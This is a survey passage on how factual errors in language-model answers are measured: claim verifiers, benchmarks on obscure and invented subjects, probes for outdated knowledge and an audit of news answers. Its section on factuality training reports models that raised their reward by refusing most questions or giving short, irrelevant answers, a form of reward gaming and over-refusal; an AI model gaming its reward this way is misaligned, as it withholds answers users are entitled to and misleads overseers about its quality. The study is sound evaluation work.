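
The second benchmark is weaker evidence because its labels came from VeriScore rather than people. VeriScore running on GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of only 63.4 against those labels, which suggests that its verdicts depend heavily on the model and the search results. SAFE's three scores on this benchmark are also nearly identical to FIRE's, which looks like a copying error.

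EAVer's confidence rule, which lets it skip searches, cut searches per answer from 7.7 to 4.1 on FaStFact-Bench and raised macro-F1 from 72.2 to 74.1. On the second benchmark, EAVer still got 15% of high-confidence claims wrong, along with 33% of medium-confidence claims and 20% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims with obscure names or technical terms lead to precise searches, while half-familiar claims lead to vague ones. For instance, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

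EAVer uses the verifier's confidence rather than that of the model that wrote the answer. If the writing model makes a confident error, EAVer therefore skips the search only if the verifier is confident about that claim and the others in its group. This makes EAVer less vulnerable than semantic entropy to errors that the writing model makes consistently, provided the two models make different errors.

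### Keeping sentences and qualifiers together

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, try to avoid splitting sentences. Their system draws a graph of how a sentence connects the people, places and other things it mentions. If the graph is small and in one piece, the verifier judges the whole sentence, so Hellberg's team of 12 would keep its qualifier. If the graph is large or in several pieces, the verifier checks each connection separately. It then rewrites any unresolved parts as new claims and searches again.

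Wang and colleagues matched the FaStFact-Bench claims to 5,020 sentences and tested the systems with GPT-4o-mini. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact all judged, their balanced accuracies were 73.8%, 74.4% and 65.1%, respectively. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing gives 50%. ElementCheck thus did about as well as VeriScore while using 21 searches per answer instead of 34. When the systems also had to separate contradicted from unresolved sentences, ElementCheck reached 57% and VeriScore 52%, where guessing gives 33%.

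FaStFact used only 4.7 searches per answer in this test. Zheng and colleagues report that EAVer uses about 80% fewer searches than its most search-efficient competitor, but that competitor is VeriFastScore, and they did not test FaStFact. FaStFact's low search count came with lower coverage. With GPT-4o-mini, it gave verdicts on an average of 44% of sentences across three benchmarks, compared with 74% for VeriScore and 81% for ElementCheck.

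Using more evidence did not help either. With one round of searching, a simplified version of ElementCheck caught 16% of unsupported sentences using ten search results, 11% using twenty and 9% using text from full pages. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to irrelevant material in the longer evidence. A second search aimed at the unresolved parts raised the figure for ten results from 16% to 52%.

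TriQua splits the text but stores each qualifier with the fact it belongs to. In its example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," the population is the core fact, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the date is wrong, VeriScore rejects the whole claim, while TriQua marks the date as the error and gives credit for the other two parts. A reader can then see exactly what to correct. Giving partial credit is more debatable as a measure of truth, because a population figure with the wrong year can be false.

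On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores correlated with scores from human labels at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the model that ran the system. VeriScore's correlations were 0.88 to 0.89, and RefChecker's, which uses short facts without qualifiers, were 0.86 to 0.90. All three systems were typically off by 8 to 10 percentage points on a single biography, so the choice between them matters little for scoring.

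Splitting a claim before checking it can reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tested TriQua on short claims that came with their evidence, and checking the whole claim at once worked best. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, whole-claim checking had an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. With a smaller model, it scored 87.6 and TriQua scored 83.5. After splitting, mistakenly rejecting one part is enough to reject the entire claim. Splitting is therefore mainly useful for long answers and for locating an error within a sentence.

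### Testing whether training gains were real

Developers also use these metrics to train models by rewarding answers that a verifier supports. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five such methods in their original set-ups, but none reproduced in full. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same questions.

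The table gives VeriScore's results for 490 biographies. The last column counts only claims that are both supported and relevant to the person.

| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported | Supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
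| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies are about three words long. Apart from that, the only significant gain on any test was a 0.017 increase in FactGRPO's F1@K after irrelevant claims were removed. That gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed K from 20 to 23.

The rewards explain some of these results. FactGRPO mainly rewards the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, and gives little weight to relevance. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version replied that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. Its factuality reward was 0.93 out of 1. In a test of 500 SimpleQA questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% with KnowRL's published model, but the model declined 93% of all the questions, and the number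 of correct answers fell from nine to two.

These results show that a higher factuality score can come from shorter answers, more refusals or irrelevant facts. They don't prove that the methods cannot work, because Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, on a fairly small model, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training.

The metric was also unstable. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Changing K moved F1@K by more than 0.1. When Amatya and colleagues replaced the web search with each person's Wikipedia article, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14% and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

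The earlier *FactAlign* (2024) seems to contradict this. It replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE and found very little effect. The counts from the two versions correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, but correlations can stay high even when every score falls. *FactAlign* also searched across Wikipedia, while the later test used only one article per person. When Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign's published model with a search across Wikipedia, it gained 3.1 points over its base model, close to the 2.7 points they found with web search. Restricting the search to a single article therefore probably did more damage than using Wikipedia instead of the web.

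The most useful result for error detection is a human audit of 300 claims. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts and agreed on 78% of them. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. This means the evidence it had found did support about a third of the claims it rejected as unsupported. Some of the other rejected claims may also be true, even though that evidence didn't support them.

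### Wrong sources, missing sources and shared mistakes

A verdict on a claim is only as reliable as the source used to check it. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that human checkers had rejected, and in one case the Wikipedia article was inconsistent. Its text wrongly said that the producer Sajid Nadiadwala had won several awards for the film *Kick*, and the checkers noticed the error because a table in the same article correctly listed only one.

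FActScore handles mistaken sources by defining its score as support from a source the user has chosen to trust, rather than as truth. A newsroom and a hospital could each use their own source. *FactReasoner* (2025) instead builds a probability model of how claims and retrieved passages support or contradict one another, and it was better at assessing claims than earlier systems that used only prompts. Such a model can weigh conflicting passages, but if several sites have copied the same error, the passages may all agree.

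Missing sources most affect the checking of claims about obscure subjects. In FActScore's human evaluation, Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the most widely mentioned people but only 16% of those about the least mentioned. ChatGPT was probably less accurate about the least mentioned people, but their Wikipedia articles may also have left out true facts. Of the 30 rejected claims, Wikipedia directly contradicted 13, and the checkers rejected another seven because the article did not mention something they expected it to.

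One remedy is to search more widely. Another is to report "not found" separately from "contradicted", so that readers know which flags are based on evidence. This is a harder task for models, though. Song and colleagues got worse results with three labels than with two, and ElementCheck scored only 57% on the three-way task.

The best source for checking claims about a living person may be that person. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked roughly 30 models for his own biography and checked the answers himself. Thirteen models made no errors. Others gave 2007 or 2009 as the year of his doctorate instead of 2008, named the wrong supervisor or added awards he had never won. A stranger would struggle to spot such small errors, and there may be few web pages to check them against. However, few people could check every biography of themselves.

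A verifier may also make the same factual errors as the model that wrote the claims. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims, including its own, without any sources. The table compares the share of claims it accepted with the share that people found support for.

| Writer | Human checkers | ChatGPT without sources | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
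| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

ChatGPT accepted far too many claims from itself and from InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, but was nearly right on average about PerplexityAI, whose text came partly from web searches. Shared false beliefs could explain this pattern, but so could a general tendency to accept plausible claims, especially since ChatGPT overrated InstructGPT even more than itself. Separating the two explanations would require checking each writing model's claims with verifiers from both related and unrelated model families. The Wikipedia passages removed most of ChatGPT's excess acceptance.

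Monperrus's results also suggest that good evidence can make up for a verifier's own factual errors. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors in its biography of him. But when it judged the biographies using a list of the false statements he had found across all the models, it detected 88% of the errors, and 99% of its flags were right. Matching text to a list of known errors is much easier than weighing search results, and the judge could not find any error that was missing from the list. Even on this easier task, GPT-4o-mini, which had made no errors in its own biography, found only 34% of the errors, and three quarters of its flags were wrong.

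## Question tests on obscure facts

In a question test, the testers already know the right answers, so they can mark a model's answers without searching for evidence. The test gives a clear error rate, but only for the kinds of question it contains. Many recent tests cover obscure subjects, partly because the strongest models now score highly on older trivia collections.

### How researchers measure obscurity

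*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA because existing question sets were mostly about popular subjects. The researchers drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The facts covered 16 types of relation, and the researchers turned them into questions with handwritten templates. A fact linking a film to its director, for example, would become a question about who directed the film. PopQA has about 14,000 questions and measures a subject's popularity by the number of views of its Wikipedia page.

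Other tests measure a subject's popularity by counting the links to its page or the database entries that mention the subject. The most direct measure is how often the subject appears in a model's training text, but this requires access to the text and a way to match each name to the right person or thing. Studies using page views and studies using training text both found that models answer questions about popular subjects more accurately.

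The measures of popularity don't always agree. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compared them for rivers, natural disasters and car models. For rivers, the views, edits and incoming links of English Wikipedia pages had correlations above 0.7. For disasters, no two measures had a correlation above 0.68, and the correlation between English and Chinese page views was only 0.16. A disaster that few English speakers look up may therefore be well known in China.

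Page views also measure interest in the subject of a question, while the theorem about facts seen once concerns the fact itself. A famous person's life includes many facts that almost nobody has written about. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that low frequency is only part of what makes knowledge obscure, and that it matters whether a fact is rare because of its language, culture, specialist field or date.

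### Common and rare rivers, disasters and cars

RiDiC contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, with each class split into three tiers by popularity. Each tier accounts for a third of the page views in its class, so the top tier is small. The 81 most popular rivers, out of about 41,000 with an English Wikipedia page, get a third of the views.

Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write about each subject. A modified version of FActScore split each answer into claims, usually 25 to 30, and checked them against the subject's own Wikipedia page. It then checked them again with pages from a Wikipedia search added. Only the checker had these extra pages. The table gives the share of claims in English answers that the checker found support for. Qwen's scores were close to Llama's.

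| Model and subject | Popular, own page | Obscure, own page | Popular, more pages | Obscure, more pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 63% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama, rivers | 58% | 25% | 55% | 29% |
| Llama, disasters | 72% | 43% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama, cars | 53% | 32% | 52% | 35% |

All three models did worse on obscure subjects, but part of the gap comes from having too little evidence to check their claims against. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength and brought heavy rain, local flooding and gusty winds. The storm's own page supported only the claim about winds, but pages that link to it supported the other three.

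With the extra pages, GPT-5's gap between popular and obscure rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. But most of that change came from a lower score on popular rivers, and more evidence can't make a true claim false. The checker uses only the five paragraphs it ranks highest, so paragraphs from the extra pages probably displaced useful ones. Neither column is therefore an exact error rate.

In a simpler test that didn't use the checker, Braslavski and colleagues extracted the length that each model gave for a river and compared it with the length in Wikidata. GPT-5 was off by an average of 10% for popular rivers and 17% for obscure ones, while Llama's average error rose from 7% to 63% and Qwen's from 3% to 80%. GPT-5 also gave lengths for fewer of the obscure rivers than Llama did, 420 compared with 496. Wikidata can be wrong too. It gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles instead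 of 156, so an answer of 156 miles would count as an error of 9,650%, enough to add 23 percentage points to the average for 420 rivers.

In Chinese, the checker found support for 45% to 50% of GPT-5's claims about popular subjects and 35% to 40% of those about obscure ones. Part of the drop from English comes from the checker, which found support for 53.9% of claims translated into Chinese, whereas people had found support for 61.7% of the originals. The gap between popular and obscure subjects may also be smaller than in English because popularity was defined by English page views.

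### Things that do not exist

An invented subject is the extreme case of obscurity, because no training text can contain facts about it. Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 such subjects for *PhantomBench* by recombining parts of real names and terms, such as "reversion nullius" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model does not abstain.

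The table gives this rate for invented medical, scientific and legal terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Models flagged invented terms much more often when asked whether the terms existed. A system using Gemini 3.6 Flash could ask this first and stop if the answer was no. At most 6% of the invented terms would pass that check, compared with the 42% for which the model supplied a meaning. The check would be worthwhile only if it rarely rejected real but rare terms.

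A low rate doesn't always show good judgement. Llama 3.1 8B was among the most cautious models on invented subjects, but it also abstained more than most on common real ones. Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found false or invented information about related subjects in 11.

Some of the supposed hallucinations also seem reasonable. The invented term "levamisole dermatitis" contains the name of a real drug that can cause skin reactions. Skin inflammation caused by levamisole is a plausible meaning for the term, but the test counts that answer as a hallucination unless the model signals that it is guessing.

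Jung and Gonen propose testing models on invented subjects instead of rare ones, because reliable answers about rare subjects are scarce. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, abstention rates on invented and rare subjects had a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between invented and common subjects was only 0.31, so general caution in some models can't fully explain the higher correlation.

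A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but little-known ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about little-known works because the training text contains a little information about them. The two results are compatible because the rates for invented and real subjects can rise and fall together while one stays higher. Questions about invented subjects can therefore help rank models by caution, but they can't show how often a model will be wrong about rare real subjects.

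### Accuracy and abstention in current models

A model that answers more questions may get more of them right and more of them wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, measures both. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. The model being tested has no search tool and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

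One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention or partial answer leaves the total unchanged. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

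Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. In early December, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 (at the model's highest setting) first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67.

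Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 got 79 right, and its net score is 12 points lower, so it got about 12 wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it did not get right, is therefore about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

The table compares this result with four from the original version. The numbers of wrong answers come from the same kind of arithmetic. The 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus is from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

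| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partial or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), original | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4, original | 39 | 39 | 22 | about 0 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, original | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |

Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku but gave about half as many wrong answers. A model that knows more misses fewer questions, so the same number of wrong answers is a larger share of its misses. Leaving out partial answers, Fable 5.2 gave about 91 answers per 100 questions, and 12 of them were wrong, so 13% of its answers were wrong even though its hallucination rate is 57%.

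The lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1 was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at high. Fable 5.2 had the three best net scores, at different settings, and the third was 64. Carbon's net score therefore can't be higher than 64, so its accuracy is at most about 66% and it gives between one and four wrong answers per 100 questions.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Carbon's accuracy is 60%, which implies 1.6 wrong answers per 100. Fable 5.2 then leads by 67 to 58 if each wrong answer loses one point, but Carbon leads by 55 to 43 if each loses three. Net score also has a weakness, since a model that declined every question in the original test would have come fourth out of 36.

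In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis scales the scores separately within each field, so they show which models are relatively strong in a field, but not which fields are harder.

The questions come mostly from English-language sources. Only an expert should know the answers, so the error rates apply to hard questions. A model will usually make fewer errors on everyday ones.

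### What search changes

Search can remove most errors on short questions that have one clear answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, and GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of its questions correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That is close to the highest score possible, because about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrects the set and reduces it to 1,000 questions, which models must answer without tools.

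*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and search separately. The memory test has 2,104 questions on subjects that interest many users, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. The researchers favoured less common topics and kept questions that were difficult for several open models. The search test gives every model a search tool. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 15 models.

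| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search. Across all 15 models, scores ranged from 16% to 76% from memory but only from 60% to 84% with search. A small model with a search tool can therefore come close to a much larger one, even if it remembers few obscure facts. Some of the low memory scores may also reflect abstention, because the memory test counts only right answers and Claude models tended to abstain more in AA-Omniscience. Most of the researchers work at Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro came first.

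*HalluHard* gives the same questions to models with and without search. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models must cite a source for every factual claim. A judge looks up each source, reads the full text where it can, and counts the claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the table gives the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or argument.

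| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

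A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites a paper that doesn't mention it, so these rates don't measure how often claims are false. Without search, the model also has to remember which source contains each fact, which is harder than remembering the fact. The judge makes mistakes too. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

On research questions, search eliminated most reference failures, such as citations of sources that don't exist, but left many claims that their sources did not support. The share of claims with a reference failure fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims remained partly because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links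 they found, so they often cited papers without reading the full text.

Search probably helps least with the rarest subjects. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstained on invented terms, perhaps because the search found nothing, though they did not measure this. A search for a real but rare term may return a few loosely related pages, which the model could use to build a wrong answer.

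### Obscurity as a warning before the answer

A system can look up a subject's page views before a model writes anything, and without access to the model. RiDiC's figures allow a rough estimate of how well page views would predict errors. Out of 100 claims by GPT-5 about popular rivers, 26 lack support, compared with 50 out of 100 about obscure rivers. If a system flagged every claim about an obscure river, it would catch 50 of the 76 unsupported claims but also flag 50 of the 124 supported ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.63.

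The same calculation for all three models and all three subjects gives values from 0.58 to 0.67. With the extra Wikipedia pages as evidence, GPT-5's values fall to between 0.54 and 0.58, only a little better than guessing. The estimate leaves out the middle tier, and exact page views might predict errors somewhat better than two broad groups do. But every claim about a given river would still get the same score, so page views can't show which of 25 claims in an answer is wrong.

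Question tests can do better when each question asks for a single fact, as in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues described earlier, but even there they did not help with errors that arise from real associations. Obscurity also seems to be a less useful warning sign for stronger models, since GPT-5's errors on river lengths grew much less with obscurity than those of Llama and Qwen.

Obscurity is therefore a reasonable signal for when a small model should search or pass a question to a stronger one. It is too weak a signal to justify releasing an answer unchecked just because the subject is popular. For example, coal coke is a common industrial fuel, but the question about its heating value is hard because that fact is obscure, which page views would not show.

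The system also has to identify the right subject. English Wikipedia has pages for eight Colorado Rivers, and over 3,000 river names in RiDiC's source data belong to more than one river. If a user asks about the Colorado River in Argentina and the system looks up the page views of the American one, it will rate the question as safe.

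## Tests and audits on recent events and changed facts

A test can use the same answer for years when the fact hardly changes, as with the length of a river, but other answers go out of date. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists asked chatbots in late May 2025 who the Pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died on 21 April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

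### Missing events, changed facts and bad pages

An answer can be out of date because the event it concerns happened after the model's cutoff, the date when its training text ends. It can also be out of date because a fact in the training text later changed, or because the chatbot searched the web and found old or unreliable pages.

When an event is missing from the training text, the model has nothing to recall, so uncertainty signals have a fair chance of detecting a guess. In the experiment by Ferrando and colleagues described earlier, the features for unfamiliar names were more often active on songs released after training ended. But a model may also answer that the event never happened. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle was that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in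 space and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

Changed facts are harder to detect from a model's confidence, because confidence reflects how well the model learned a fact and not whether the fact is still true. Suppose a model has learned the names of two football coaches equally well, and one of them loses his job after the training cutoff. The model still gives both names with the same token probabilities and repeats them equally often when sampled, although one is now wrong.

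A model that answers from an inaccurate page may be confident because the page is clear. External verification can also fail because the verifier's search may find the same page.

FreshQA, a 2023 question set, was an early test of how models handle recent events and changed facts. It included questions with fast-changing answers and questions with false premises. Like other tests of that period, it graded models' answers and did not examine their internals for signs that an answer might be wrong.

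### Looking for changed facts inside the model

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for such signs in six open models with up to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They used Wikidata's dated records of who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something. They turned 1,342 of these facts into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026.

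They count a fact as drifted if its recorded answer at the model's cutoff differs from the one in their April 2026 copy of Wikidata. This definition does not depend on the model's answer. If a new person took a post in 2025, the fact has drifted for a model with a 2023 cutoff, but the model can still correctly answer a question about who held the post in 2024.

Some answers were already out of date at the cutoff. Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left the club before the cutoff. A recent cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that all of a model's answers were current on that date. Older pages about a coach may outnumber newer ones about his successor.

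Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the start of the model's answer to predict drift, and tested it on facts left out of its training data. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could score well from the year in the question alone. With this restriction, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. They also widened the data to 18 kinds of fact. When they trained on 17 kinds and tested on the one left out, the average AUROC was 0.82.

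Existing detectors performed close to chance. Averaged over the six models, semantic entropy scored 0.54, semantic entropy probes 0.56 and the difference in probability between the top tokens 0.49. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because only their probe had learned from drift labels. The results still support the argument about the two coaches, since a fact that later changed looks much like one that did not.

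A simulation in which only 20% of the answers could be looked up gives a better idea of practical value. Each method chose which ones to look up, and the system kept the model's own answer for the rest.

| How the system chose answers to check | Share of outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 20% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| How often the fact had changed before | 49% |
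| Drift probe | 63% |

Entropy did more than twice as well as chance in the simulation, so "near chance" understates how useful uncertainty signals can be. The AUROCs measured whether the fact had changed, while the simulation counted outdated answers. Among answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff, 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy carried no information. Entropy still missed more than half of the outdated answers. Selecting answers by entropy would have required checking 29% of them to reach the accuracy that the drift probe reached with 20%.

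Also, every simulated lookup returned the correct answer for the right year. A real search sometimes returns an old page, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

It may seem odd that a probe can detect changes that the model never read about. It must be predicting them from what the model learned earlier, such as how often a post changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues tested a simple formula based on that idea, which needs no access to the model:

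risk of change = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. For a post that used to change hands every four years, the risk after two years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. For one that changed hands every year, it is 86%. On the 92% of questions about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91. On the other 8%, the formula did no better than chance and the probe had an AUROC of 0.78.

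The probe thus uses something beyond the rate of change, though it isn't clear what. Elbadry and colleagues argue that it draws on each model's own knowledge. They asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so some of the difference could come from the probes instead of the models.

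They also found that the drift direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Removing those two directions from the hidden states changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002, so the drift signal isn't just uncertainty. However, the probe worked less well on facts with few dated mentions in a large sample of training text. Its AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest.

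The formula may be the more useful result for someone using a closed model, because it requires only a record of past changes and detected more outdated answers than entropy did.

### Losing track of the date

A model may have learned both the old and new answers to a question but answer for the wrong year. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tested this with about 1.47 million short chains of questions built from Wikidata. The first question in a chain might be who was Britain's prime minister in 2012, and the next who was deputy prime minister "at that time". Other follow-ups don't refer to the date, so the model has to carry it over.

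Atri and colleagues measured how often a model gave the present-day answer when the correct historical answer was different. The table shows this rate and overall accuracy. They used two versions of each conversation, one that kept the model's own earlier answers and one that replaced them with correct ones.

| Model | Accuracy, correct history | Accuracy, own history | Present-day answer, correct history | Present-day answer, own history |
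|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 44% | 29% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 32% | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 20% | 8% | 1% |

The first three models often gave the present-day answer even when everything earlier in the conversation was correct, but this explains only some of their errors. DeepSeek-V3 rarely gave the present-day answer and had the lowest accuracy with a correct history, so most of its errors must have had other causes, such as not knowing the facts. Several of these models are now old, and the rates may not apply to their successors.

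Models are also inconsistent about what year it is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the year directly and also had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is in the past and "will" implies that it is in the future. For post-trained models, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the post-training data. A model used two years after that data ends may therefore behave as if it were still two years earlier, unless it is told the date.

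Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a remedy, putting the date in the prompt. The models then stated the new year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs changed to match in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years made the verbs match the stated year in one of eight models.

The 1.7% figure covers 351 target years, at most 21 of which can lie within ten years of any one cutoff. It is therefore weak evidence about the small shift a chatbot usually needs, and it measures verb tense rather than outdated facts. Still, a chatbot that correctly states today's date may not be using that date in the rest of its answer.

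### News answers from four assistants

Public chatbots can search the web, which should help with missing events and changed facts. For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025. In each prompt, they told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialization (opinions the assistant added to a broadcaster's reporting).

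The study's best-known figure is that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. This isn't a rate of false statements, because it also counts poor sourcing and missing context. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, and included missing links and links that did not support the text. Significant accuracy problems, including altered or invented quotations, affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%.

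The assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy, so the differences in their overall figures mostly reflect sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for the other two. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

Outdated information was among the most common accuracy problems, even when the assistants searched the web. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A program could have caught this error by comparing the article's date with the question's date. That check would not have caught Gemini's answer to Radio France in May 2025, which presented Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility even though it cited a White House page with the correct information.

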